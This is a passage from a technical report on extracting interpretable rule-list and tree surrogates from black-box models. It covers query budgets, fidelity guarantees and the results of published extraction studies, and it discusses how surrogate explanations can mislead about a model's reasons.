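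### Reducing the attributes first

Exact search is also feasible here if we keep only some of the attributes. The table shows what it takes to find a five-rule list within five percentage points of the best list that uses only those attributes. The times assume that the search processes a million sets per second with 904 samples, and proportionally fewer with more samples.

| Attributes kept | Sets of five | Labelled samples | Time on one processor |
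|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 142,506 | 22,700 | 4 seconds |
| 100 | 75 million | 27,500 | 38 minutes |
| 300 | 20 billion | 31,900 | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8.25 trillion | 36,700 | 11 years |

The sample sizes assume that the analyst chose the attributes using other data. An analyst who uses the same samples for both steps should draw the full 36,700.

The search guarantees nothing about lists that use discarded attributes, but on uniform inputs, the low influence of those attributes limits how much agreement with the model the analyst can lose. Suppose the best list tests an attribute that changes the model's output on fewer than 1% of inputs when flipped. Suppose we then pick "present" or "absent" at random and apply the list to a copy of each input with the attribute set to that value. Because the value is random, the copy is also a uniform input, so the list disagrees with the model on it as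 often as before. Setting the value changes the attribute only half the time, and flipping it changes the model's output on fewer than 1% of inputs, so disagreement on the original inputs rises by less than half a percentage point on average. The better of the two values does at least as well as this average, and fixing the attribute at that value gives a list that no longer tests it and still has at most five rules. Even if the filter discards all five attributes in the best list, the total loss is below 2.5 points.

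To apply this filter, the analyst can flip each attribute in turn in 459 random inputs and keep the attributes that ever change the output. With probability at least 95%, this keeps every attribute in the best list that has an influence of 1% or more. The filter is meant to reduce computing time, but it takes about 460,000 queries, more than ten times as many as random labelling. If most of the 1,000 attributes have some influence, it doesn't reduce computing time at all.

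The same guarantee holds whenever the attributes are independent, but it can fail when they aren't. If the model takes a majority vote among three fields that always agree, as in the construction against local queries, the filter discards all three, even though a rule that tests any one of them would match the model perfectly. Grouping such fields and changing them together avoids this problem.

A branch-and-bound search such as CORELS may handle more attributes than the table suggests. If the analyst stops it before it finishes, the partial lists it has not yet ruled out still give a lower limit on the best possible score, so the analyst knows the most a longer search could gain on that sample.

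A heuristic search, such as a greedy method that tolerates mismatches, can use all 1,000 attributes and finish in seconds. But we can't tell how close its list is to the best without an exact search or a separate upper limit on what any list can achieve.

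## Extraction methods in use and the fidelity they report

Most extraction methods in use grow a tree or a list by greedy heuristic search. They differ mainly in where their inputs come from, how many they use and what form the surrogate takes.

### Drawing new inputs at each node

A program that grows a decision tree from one fixed sample runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. With uniform inputs, for example, only about 28 of 904 samples reach a node five tests deep. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 to explain neural networks, avoids this by running the model on new inputs at each node.

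1. Estimate from the training data how often each attribute takes each value.
2. Pick the node where a further test could raise fidelity most. This is the node with the largest product of two numbers: the share of inputs that reach it, and the share of those on which its current output disagrees with the model.
3. Count the training examples that reach this node. If there are fewer than a set minimum, draw extra inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to the node, and run the model on them.
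4. Choose the test that best separates the yes outputs from the no outputs, and return to step 2 until the tree reaches its size limit.

If the minimum is 1,000 and only 30 training examples reach a node, TREPAN draws 970 new inputs there. Choosing five tests this way takes at most 5,000 queries. A test can also have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". This form suits models whose output depends on a count, such as the majority vote, but it is harder to read than a one-attribute rule.

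TREPAN draws each attribute separately, so it can produce impossible inputs such as the 19-year-old with a 20-year-old account. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) reduced this problem by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs. Each part of the mixture describes a cluster of similar inputs, so attributes that occur together in the data tend to occur together in the new inputs. As in TREPAN, the inputs for each node must satisfy the tests above it.

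They also proved that, as the number of inputs per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. Extra queries therefore reduce sampling error but can't correct a poor greedy choice. For example, if the model outputs true when exactly one of A and B is true, and inputs are uniform, neither attribute alone predicts the output. The greedy procedure then can't identify A or B as a useful first test, however many queries it makes.

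### Fitting rules to a single sample

RuleMatrix, by Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), produces a rule list as this report defines it. It estimates the distribution of the training inputs, draws a sample from it and runs the model on the sample. It then divides numeric features into ranges, collects conditions that occur often, and uses a Bayesian method to search for a short list that fits the model's outputs well. The analyst sees the list as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per feature.

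Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, use existing records and construct no new inputs. Their method, BETA, produces a two-level rule set. The outer conditions divide the inputs into groups, such as "age 50 or over", and the inner rules give the outputs within each group. The rules have no order, so the method has to discourage overlaps between them. It searches for a set that scores well on five measures:

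- few conditions in total
- few features that appear in both the outer and the inner conditions
- few records that satisfy more than one rule
- many records that satisfy at least one rule
- few disagreements with the model

The analyst sets upper limits on the number of rules, their width and the number of groups. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a local search is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible combined score. This guarantee is weak and does not apply to fidelity itself.

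BETA was tested on a five-layer neural network that labels people as depressed or healthy, using health records from about 33,000 people. It reached about 85% agreement with the network using an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. Ten is still far more than in the lists considered so far.

A user study compared how well people could read the surrogates. The 33 participants each saw one surrogate for the network and answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman would certainly get the output "healthy".

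| Surrogate | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Unordered rule set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| BETA, with groups chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

A separate group of 11 people tried the last version. Lakkaraju and Caruana argue that rule lists are harder to read because understanding one rule requires checking all the rules above it. The surrogates differed in their rules as well as their format, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rules' order alone.

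### Trees with a guaranteed fidelity

None of these methods gives the number of queries needed for a given fidelity in advance. Ozaki and colleagues address this with TREPAC, which uses a counting bound to choose the sample size and draws all its inputs at the start. The bound holds only if every input comes from the same distribution. TREPAN violates this condition by drawing extra inputs at each node, and Ozaki and colleagues leave the theory for that case to future work.

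One study applied TREPAC to four language models that fill in a missing word in a sentence: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. Each test sentence has a blank followed by a birth period, a place and an occupation, as in "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The output is the pronoun, "he" or "she", to which the model assigns the higher probability. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give 22 attributes and 360 possible sentences.

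Sophie Blum and colleagues had already extracted rules from the same models in 2023, using a version of an algorithm by Angluin. They capped the number of random tests they used in place of equivalence queries, so their rules had no guarantee.

The target was at least 80% fidelity with 90% confidence (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1). The number of queries depends on the size of the tree and how many mismatches the analyst accepts in the sample.

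| Tests in the tree | No mismatches | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

These figures are based on there being t^22 possible trees with t tests. A direct count, which includes trees that compute the same function, gives fewer at ten tests but far more at 18. Under the standard bound, using the direct count raises the number of queries needed for 18 tests and no mismatches from 321 to 456. The samples for the largest trees may therefore be too small for the stated guarantee.

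After running the model on the sample, TREPAC repeatedly adds the test that makes the outputs in each branch as uniform as possible. It stops when the mismatches fall to the allowed number or the tree reaches its size limit. In the experiments, the trees needed 18 tests to eliminate the mismatches for all four models, but only ten to reduce them to five or fewer.

Because there are only 360 sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could run each model on all of them and calculate the exact fidelity. The table gives averages over ten runs, for trees of up to ten tests fitted to 409 queries. The last column is an estimate. It assumes that the queries were drawn uniformly at random, which would cover about 245 of the 360 sentences, and that the mismatch rate on those sentences was the same as in the sample.

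| Model | Mismatches in the sample | Fidelity on all 360 sentences | Estimated fidelity on unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 99.1% | 98% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 97.3% | 94% |
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 96.0% | 92% |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 94.4% | 87% |

The observed fidelity is 14 to 19 percentage points above the guaranteed 80%. Part of the gap arises because the guarantee has to hold for any distribution of inputs and for every tree that fits the sample. Another part arises because there were few sentences, so about two-thirds of those used to test each tree had also been used to fit it. On the remaining third, the gap shrinks to 7 to 18 points.

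For RoBERTa-base, the trees had 8.2 mismatches on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. So some of the ten runs probably exceeded the accepted ten mismatches, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

A tree can also meet an 80% fidelity guarantee without capturing how the model decides. The most common rule in the extracted trees was that nurses get "she". If a model answered "she" for nurses and "he" for everyone else, a tree that always answered "he" would have 87.5% fidelity. The trees are still useful for finding bias, because they show that occupation matters most, followed by birth period and place.

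There are only 360 possible sentences, so an analyst would do better to run the model on all of them, which takes fewer than 409 queries and leaves no sampling error. The method is more useful when the template has too many combinations to check. In the study, each query took about 1.6 seconds on a laptop for the base models and 3.1 seconds for the large ones, while building a tree took less than a millisecond. At 1.6 seconds per query, the running example's 904 samples would take 24 minutes, and the 36,700 for the agnostic case would take about 16 hours.

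### Whole models and single decisions

The language models in that study behaved much like small trees, but Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* where a short surrogate fits less well. They surveyed 54 people about Italian recipes and trained a neural network for each person. Each network takes two recipes and predicts whether the person prefers the first, prefers the second or is uncertain. For the ten most accurate networks, they fitted surrogates with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples.

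Each surrogate contains at most five constraints, such as "the more stewing, the higher the cost", which add to or subtract from a recipe's cost. The constraints have priorities, and the recipe with the lower cost at the highest priority wins. If the costs are equal, they are compared at the next priority. When each constraint has its own priority, the surrogate works much like a rule list whose conditions compare two recipes.

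The inputs are random pairs of recipes, and the network labels 45, 105 or 190 of them. On 105 other pairs, the surrogates' average fidelity was between 65% and 74%. More queries did not reliably raise fidelity. With all the features, it was 66.6% for 45 labeled pairs, 71.6% for 105 and 65.0% for 190. Fossemò and colleagues found that the 190 labeled pairs happened to resemble the network's training data less than the 105 labeled pairs did, which may explain the drop.

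The fidelity figures may also overstate how well the surrogates mimic the model. Average recall, the share of each output that the surrogate reproduces, was between 35% and 49%. If this average gives the three outputs equal weight, as is common, a surrogate that always gives the same output would score 33%.

Computing time was a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. The search took 72 seconds with 45 pairs and more than six hours with 190. Fossemò and colleagues reduced this to a minute or less with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a few weighted sums of them. Fidelity stayed about the same or rose slightly. To keep the result readable, they translated each sum back into its most heavily weighted features. They did this after fitting, so the reported fidelity is presumably for the constraints on the sums, not the simplified version people read.

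They also fitted a separate surrogate to each of 100 single decisions. Each surrogate was trained on copies of one pair of recipes with small random changes, then tested on whether it matched the network's output for the original pair. Fidelity was about 84% to 86% with moderate changes. With the smallest changes, it reached 98%, and the surrogates averaged only about one constraint.

This higher figure is weak evidence about the network's reasoning, because the smallest changes often leave more than 90% of the copies with the same output, so always predicting that output would score nearly as high. The averages also exclude the 5% to 10% of cases in which the search returned no constraints. Counting those cases as failures lowers the 98% to between 88% and 93%. An anchor for a single decision avoids part of this problem, because it also describes which inputs the rule applies to.

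### Surrogates that use the model's internals

A black box made of decision trees, such as a random forest, already contains thousands of rules. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, choose a few of them with integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when each decision is yes or no. Their regression experiments use 500 trees of depth 3, each with at most eight leaves, which gives at most 4,000 candidate rules with up to three conditions each. The integer program selects at most 15 of these rules.

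Every training record must satisfy exactly one of the chosen rules. Within this constraint, the program balances low prediction error against the use of conditions that occur often across the forest. A solution with at most 15 rules always exists, because the leaves of any single tree assign each record to one rule. If a new input satisfies several rules, the surrogate applies the one that covers the most training records. If it satisfies none, the surrogate predicts the most common class or the average value.

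The method needs the trees themselves and a set of records, but choosing the rules takes no further queries. It measures prediction error against the true labels, so it is designed more directly for accuracy than for fidelity. Bonasera and Carrizosa report that its predictions are competitive in fidelity with those of other extraction methods.

Two additional measures assess how well the rules represent the forest's structure. The first is the share of trees from which the list contains at least one complete path, and the second is the share from which it contains at least one condition. A list can score badly on the first and still predict well. If no two trees share a path, 15 rules can represent at most 15 of the 500 trees, or 3%.

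Researchers have also found short surrogates for neural networks by reading their activations, but these surrogates are not if-then rules. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of further rows without additional training. The surrogate for one network, TabPFNv2, is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the network's attention to each row at layer 9. The surrogate for another, TabICLv2, averages the network's final internal representations of the rows in each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

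Biloš and colleagues call a surrogate faithful if it passes four tests:

- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with those of the network.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
- Its outputs agree with the network's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. This measure discounts chance agreement, and 0.8 corresponds to 90% fidelity when both give each of two outputs half the time.
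- It still works after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network that the surrogate names.

The vote passed on 40 of 49 datasets, and the nearest-average rule on 43. The surrogates were not interchangeable, as the nearest-average rule lost 33 percentage points of accuracy on TabPFNv2 and the vote lost 40 on TabICLv2, although the networks were about equally accurate. Each surrogate fits in one sentence because it uses quantities that the network has already computed. It therefore shows how the network combines these quantities, but not which features of a row led to them.

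### A language model as the auditor

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model can describe a black box by choosing its own queries. The black boxes were built from a trial with 19,435 patients and used 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict outcomes within six months of a stroke. Four of the original models predicted death and four predicted death or dependency. Each set had a logistic regression, an additive boosting model, boosted trees and a neural network. Liu and Yang also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each.

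The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write short programs that ran the black box on any inputs it chose, but it couldn't see the internals or the patient records. It wasn't told that flaws had been planted in some of the models. Liu and Yang ran three audits of each of the 32 models and set the judging rules before the first run.

The resulting surrogates are formulas, not rule lists. They predict the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Each formula adds up a constant, multiples of single inputs, terms that start to rise or fall above a threshold, and products of two inputs. The median formula had 128 terms. Liu and Yang point out that a clinician could test such a formula but couldn't read it at a glance.

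Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate's R² averaged 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a 42-term formula fitted by an analyst. It was highest for logistic regression (0.995) and lowest for neural networks (0.941). Repeating the audit on two of the neural networks with access to the weights barely changed R², which was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

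R² can be roughly converted to fidelity, the share of matching yes/no outputs, by assuming that the two sets of log-odds are jointly normal and that each model outputs yes when its log-odds are above average. An R² of 0.976 then corresponds to about 95% fidelity, and 0.941 to about 92%. The real figures depend on the cut-off a clinician would use.

Some of the planted flaws were rules. In eight models, Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, which reduces a 50% risk to 27%. These groups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients. The auditor found this flaw in all 24 runs. Eight other models had a reversed risk factor, and eight more had an artificial step at a threshold. Across all three types, the auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the model with the smallest reversal.

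A script that uses only queries found all 24 flaws. It looks for unusual predictions in groups defined by combinations of up to three conditions. The script was designed to look for known types of flaw and was given a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also named the three types of flaw, so the test doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected type.

A program could check 1,089 of the auditor's other reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A short rule list written by a language model therefore needs the same check on fresh inputs as any other surrogate.

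A description can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the original models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

### When checking an attribute costs a model call

In all these studies, finding out which attributes an input has takes almost no work. It takes more when the black box is a language model that reads free text and the rules use conditions such as "the message asks for medical advice". A person or, often in practice, another language model then has to judge whether each message meets each condition.

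In the running example, filling in the attributes with one call for each attribute of each message takes 904,000 calls, in addition to the 904 queries to the black box. Asking about 50 attributes per call reduces the number of calls to 18,080. Narrowing the attributes to 30 first reduces it to 904, one call per message, but risks losing a relevant attribute.

Using the finished list takes far fewer calls than learning it. If each condition holds for half of the messages that reach it, a list of one-attribute rules needs fewer than two calls per message on average.

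Errors in the attributes also affect fidelity. Suppose the black box refuses exactly the messages that ask for medical advice, and the second model misjudges this for 5% of messages. The correct one-rule surrogate then has a measured fidelity of 95%. A person who applies the rule by hand may get a different result, because people and models can disagree about what counts as medical advice.

Choosing queries is also harder, because a binary search needs hybrids of two inputs, and rewriting a message to remove one attribute can change several others. Ozaki and colleagues use a sentence template, so the analyst knows each sentence's attributes without using a model to identify them, and can swap "nurse" for "boxer" without changing anything else. But the surrogate then describes the model only on sentences that follow the template.

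### Reported fidelity and the theoretical budgets

The table shows the most nearly comparable results. All the surrogates were fitted to the model's outputs, but they differ in form and in how their fidelity was measured.

| Study | Black-box model | Attributes | Queries | Size of surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozaki and colleagues | Four language models | 22 | 409 | Tree with up to 10 tests | 94.4% to 99.1% |
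| Lakkaraju and Caruana | Five-layer network | Not reported | Up to about 33,000 existing records | Rule set, about 10 conditions per rule | About 85% |
| Fossemò and colleagues, whole model | Ten preference networks | Up to 48 | 45 to 190 | 1 to 5 constraints | 65% to 74% |
| Fossemò and colleagues, single decisions | Ten preference networks | Up to 48 | 45 to 190 per decision | 1 or 2 constraints | 84% to 98%, with moderate to very small changes |
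| Liu and Yang | 32 clinical models | 25 | Not reported; median of 12 program runs | Formula with 128 terms | R² of 0.976 |

Each program run in the clinical audit could query the model on many inputs at once, so 12 is not the number of queries.

For a list of five one-attribute rules with ε = δ = 0.05, the counting bounds give about 520 samples for 22 attributes and 600 for 48 when some list fits the model exactly. When no list does (the agnostic case), they give about 21,400 and 24,500. The 409 queries to the language models are slightly below the exact-fit bounds, and the 45 to 190 queries to the preference networks are far below them. Both are a small fraction of the agnostic bounds. The 33,000 health records exceed all these figures, but longer rules require more samples. Five rules with ten conditions each, chosen from only 25 attributes, would raise the agnostic bound to about 94,000.

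The surrogates for the language models came close to or exceeded 95% fidelity with fewer queries than the bounds require, because the bounds cover the worst-case model and distribution. A few occupations decided most of the outputs, and the greedy program found them easily. Five constraints were a poor match for the preference networks, and raising the number of queries from 45 to 190 didn't change that. In these studies, fidelity depended more on how well the surrogate's form suited the model than on the number of queries.

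## Judging a fitted list

A five-rule list that matches all of its 904 fitting samples comes with a guarantee of 95% fidelity. Most lists have no such guarantee, because a heuristic found them, the sample was too small, or some outputs didn't match. The analyst can still measure such a list's fidelity by running the model on new inputs. The number of queries this test needs doesn't depend on the number of attributes or on how the learner found the list.

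### Testing on fresh samples

The analyst fixes the list, draws m new inputs from the distribution of interest, runs the model on each and records the share of matching outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share differs from the true fidelity by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Estimating fidelity to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 labelled samples. That number is large enough for any true fidelity, including 50%, where sampling error is largest. When the true fidelity is near 95%, the normal approximation gives about 460 samples for the same margin and confidence.

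Checking only whether the list meets the 95% fidelity target takes fewer queries. If the list's fidelity is below 95%, the probability that it matches the model on 59 fresh inputs in a row is less than 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. A list that matches on all 59 therefore has at least 95% fidelity, with 95% confidence.

This short test rejects many good lists because a single mismatch fails them. Allowing some mismatches takes more samples but rejects fewer good lists. Every row in the table gives the same protection against accepting a list with less than 95% agreement.

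| Mismatches allowed | Fresh samples | Chance that a list with 98% fidelity passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 92% |

The analyst has to choose a row of the table before running the model, because starting with 59 samples and moving down a row after each failure would give a bad list several chances to pass.

The samples used for fitting can't be used for this test, because the learner chose the list for its agreement with them. Suppose the model is a parity of 20 attributes and inputs are uniform, so every one-rule list has 50% fidelity. With 1,000 attributes, there are 2,000 lists of the form "if A, yes; otherwise no" or the reverse. On 59 samples, the average list matches about half of the outputs, but the best one typically matches 42 or 43, an apparent fidelity of about 72%. On 59 new samples, the same list matches only about 50%.

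A guarantee based on the fitting samples has to allow for every list the learner might have chosen, which is why it takes 904 samples instead of 59. Testing several lists on one fresh sample and keeping the best creates the same problem on a smaller scale. For 20 lists, dividing the 5% risk among them raises the number of agreements required from 59 to 117. If the analyst changes a list after seeing where it failed, the new list has to be tested on new samples, because the old ones have now been used for fitting.

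### Each rule and each group

A list can pass the test and still fail badly for some people. Suppose 6% of loan applicants are self-employed, and the model judges them mainly on their business accounts, which the list never tests. The list matches the model on 50% of self-employed applicants and 97.9% of the others. Its overall fidelity is

0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 97.9% = 95%.

The list and the model disagree on about 230 of the 4,600 test samples, and about 138 of those disagreements concern self-employed applicants. These applicants make up 6% of the sample but 60% of the disagreements, so the pattern is easy to spot. The analyst should then confirm the problem on new inputs, because a search through 1,000 attributes will turn up some patterns by chance.

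Confirming a failure this severe takes only a few queries. If the list agrees with the model on half of self-employed applicants, it will match the model on five random ones in a row with probability 1/32. Showing that the list works well for even a small group takes as many queries as showing it for the whole population. The analyst may have to look through about 980 random applicants to find 59 who are self-employed, but needs to run the model only on those 59.

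Individual rules need the same check, since people read each rule as a claim about the model. On uniform inputs, the fifth rule of a list decides so few inputs that getting them all wrong would lower overall fidelity by only 3.1 points. The list shows which rule decides an input, so the analyst can again select a rule's inputs before running the model.

The table gives the total number of queries needed for all the results in the same row to hold at once with 95% confidence. A five-rule list has six parts, counting the default.

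| What the analyst checks | 95% fidelity, no disagreements | Fidelity within 5 points | Fidelity within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list, or one group | 59 | 738 | 4,612 |
| Each of the six parts | 564 | 6,582 | 41,106 |
| Each of 20 groups | 2,340 | 26,740 | 167,120 |

These totals assume that every part or group needs its own samples, but groups often overlap. An applicant who is both self-employed and under 30 counts toward both groups.

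Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in real data. They fitted simple models to two types of black box on four datasets covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Their measures include the largest amount by which any group's fidelity falls below the average and the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) adopted both.

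Balagopalan and colleagues found differences of up to 7% between groups, while fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below average. Averaging the differences over all pairs of groups can hide a large gap for one group. If one group out of five has fidelity 20 points below the other four, the average difference between pairs is only eight points. Giving the groups equal weight during fitting, or more weight to those with poor fidelity, reduced the gaps but did not remove them. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) examined six explanation methods on three datasets and found some, including the popular method SHAP, more prone to such disparities than others.

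Poor fidelity in one group can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the loan model approves 30% of self-employed applicants and 60% of the rest, while the list approves 60% of both. An auditor who relies on the list will miss the model's 30-point gap in approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the list's estimate of this gap equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors, counting a wrong approval as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1.

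Equal fidelity across groups therefore doesn't prevent this error. If the list has 95% fidelity in each of two groups, but all its mistakes are wrong approvals in one and wrong refusals in the other, its gap in approval rates will be off by ten percentage points. An auditor who wants approval rates should measure them directly on the model.

### When the inputs change

Let D be the distribution that supplied the test inputs and D′ a later one, and suppose no input is more than B times as likely under D′ as under D. Adding up the probabilities of all inputs on which list and model disagree then gives

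disagreement under D′ ≤ B × disagreement under D.

Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises from 6% to 18%, while the mix of applicants within each group stays the same. No applicant type becomes more than three times as common, so the disagreement rises from 5% to at most 15%. It is actually 10.7%, because part of the original 5% came from the other applicants, who have become less common. An analyst who expects a threefold change and wants 95% fidelity afterwards needs to show that the disagreement is at most 1.67% now, which takes 179 agreements in a row.

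If no such B exists, the old figure by itself does not guarantee any level of fidelity on future applicants. Suppose the lender starts to accept applicants who are paid in a foreign currency, none of whom appeared under D. The list could disagree with the model on every one of them and still have 100% fidelity under D. If all future applicants are paid this way, fidelity can fall to zero. If they make up 10% of future applicants and the rest are distributed as before, a disagreement rate of 5% can rise to at most 14.5%.

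Even when B exists, it can be too large to help. Many theorems about rule lists assume uniform inputs. If an archive holds a million different applicants, each equally likely, then each has a probability of one in a million, but under the uniform distribution over 1,000 attributes each has a probability of about 10^−301. B is then about 10^295, so 95% fidelity on uniform inputs doesn't guarantee any fidelity on real applicants.

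The simplest remedy is to repeat the test on recent inputs. If the model is no longer available, the analyst can reweight the old samples to match the new distribution, provided the density ratios are known. With ratios of up to three, Hoeffding's bound requires nine times as many samples for a two-point margin, or about 41,500. Neither method helps if the lender has retrained the model, because the old outputs then belong to a different model. The list needs a new test against the current one.

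### Refitting can give a different list

Two analysts who fit lists to the same model with different random samples may get different rules. Suppose the two best lists have fidelities of 95.0% and 94.9% and give different outputs on 1% of inputs. Picking the better one with 95% probability takes about 27,000 samples and improves fidelity by 0.1 percentage points. If the two lists have equal fidelity, no number of samples will give a reason to prefer one.

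Two rule lists that each disagree with the model on at most 5% of inputs disagree with each other on at most 10%. But they may test different attributes, and people read a surrogate mainly to learn about those attributes.

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) studies how many queries it takes to get the same decision tree every time.

1. Generate inputs that resemble the training data and reach this node, and run the model on them.
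2. Find the best test, and estimate for each rival the probability that a new sample would favour it instead.
3. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen risk, such as 10%, generate more inputs and repeat.
4. Otherwise, accept the test and move on to the next node.

The number of extra inputs depends on how close the rivals are. Keeping the risk to 10% requires a lead of about 1.28 standard errors over a single rival. If the lead is 0.4 standard errors with 1,000 inputs, the method needs about 10,000 inputs in total, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

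In a simulation with five numeric features, Zhou and colleagues fitted five-layer trees to one random forest 100 times, capping the number of inputs per node at 10,000, 100,000 or a million. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs on average, and raising the cap barely changed this. All 100 trees had the same structure only at the highest cap. At a million inputs per test, a list of five tests would take up to five million queries, over 5,000 times the 904 that suffice for fidelity in the exact-fit case.

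Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to a questionnaire for severe depression, with 88 questions and data from 836 patients. With the resulting tree, a patient answers at most five questions, and they report that it retains 90% consistency. With up to 500,000 generated inputs per node, the method produced the same tree in 86 of 100 runs. Some nodes reached that limit before the method could separate the best tests.

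Whether this matters depends on how people use the tree. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the tree replaces the model, it correctly explains its own decisions even if chance determined its structure. If people use the tree to learn about the original model, they need a reproducible result. A reproducible result can still be poor, because a greedy method can make the same bad choice every time. The study also kept the random forest fixed, so it did not test whether a forest trained on new data would lead to a different tree. Boix-Adserà cites a 2022 paper that extends the idea beyond trees by treating the choice among all possible surrogates as a multiple-testing problem.

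An analyst who can't run millions of queries can refit the list to resampled versions of the same data, which takes no new queries, and report how often each rule appears. If income appears in half of the lists and savings in the other half, readers should know that the data don't support one over the other.

### Matching outputs and matching reasons

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that even a surrogate with high fidelity must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and readers can't trust any of them unless they can tell which ones are wrong.

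This objection is strong when the reader has only the list. A reader who can still run the model can check with one query whether the list matches the model's output for a particular applicant. If it doesn't, the reader can discard the explanation for that applicant.

The other objection is that a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, and a single query doesn't answer it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, only that the linear model could not show that COMPAS used race. She suggests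 calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

The mistake can also run the other way, and fairwashing is the use of a harmless-looking explanation to make an unfair model appear fair.

Fidelity on random samples reveals little about which features a model uses. Suppose the loan model tests whether an applicant's income is above 30,000 and never uses district, but testing whether the applicant lives in a certain district would give the same answer for 97% of applicants. If a list that tests income matches the model exactly, replacing its income test with the district test leaves its fidelity at 97% or higher. The new list passes a 95% fidelity threshold, but it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the lender discriminates by district.

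An analyst can test whether a model relies on district by changing only the district in real applicants' records. If the output stays the same for 59 randomly chosen applicants, the analyst can be 95% confident that such a change affects fewer than 5% of applicants. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 applicants, and each applicant requires two queries. Some of the altered applicants may be unrealistic, but the result still rules out the claim that the model generally relies on district. The test shows only what the model's output depends on. No set of queries can reveal how the model computes that output, because two programs can give the same output for every possible input and compute it in different ways.

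A defender of surrogates can reply that many audits don't need the model's reasons. If a regulator wants to know which applicants the lender refuses, a list that predicts refusals accurately is enough, whichever attributes it uses. Ozaki and colleagues extracted trees from language models and found that nurses usually get "she". This finding describes the models' outputs, so it holds however the models produced the pronoun.

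The reply works for descriptions but not for advice or predictions about changes. The list with the district rule correctly describes who is refused today, but it would mislead an applicant who moved house to get a loan, and it would become less accurate if rich and poor districts became more mixed. Checking whether an attribute causes a refusal therefore requires changing only that attribute, though enough fresh samples from the group concerned will do for checking a claim about refusal rates.

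Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start. She notes that a three-rule list found by CORELS predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A court choosing a tool can follow this advice, but an outside auditor has to examine the model already in use.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what someone already knows about a model. Suppose an applicant knows the model's family, such as decision trees of any depth, and its output for their own case. The plausible models are all members of the family that give this output, and an explanation rules out those for which it would be false.

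Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the set of models it leaves is less complex than the original set, as measured by Rademacher complexity. This measures how well, on average, the best-fitting model in a set can match random labels on n random inputs. If an explanation rules out a few models but the rest can match random labels as well as before, it has not, in this sense, limited what the model might do on other inputs.

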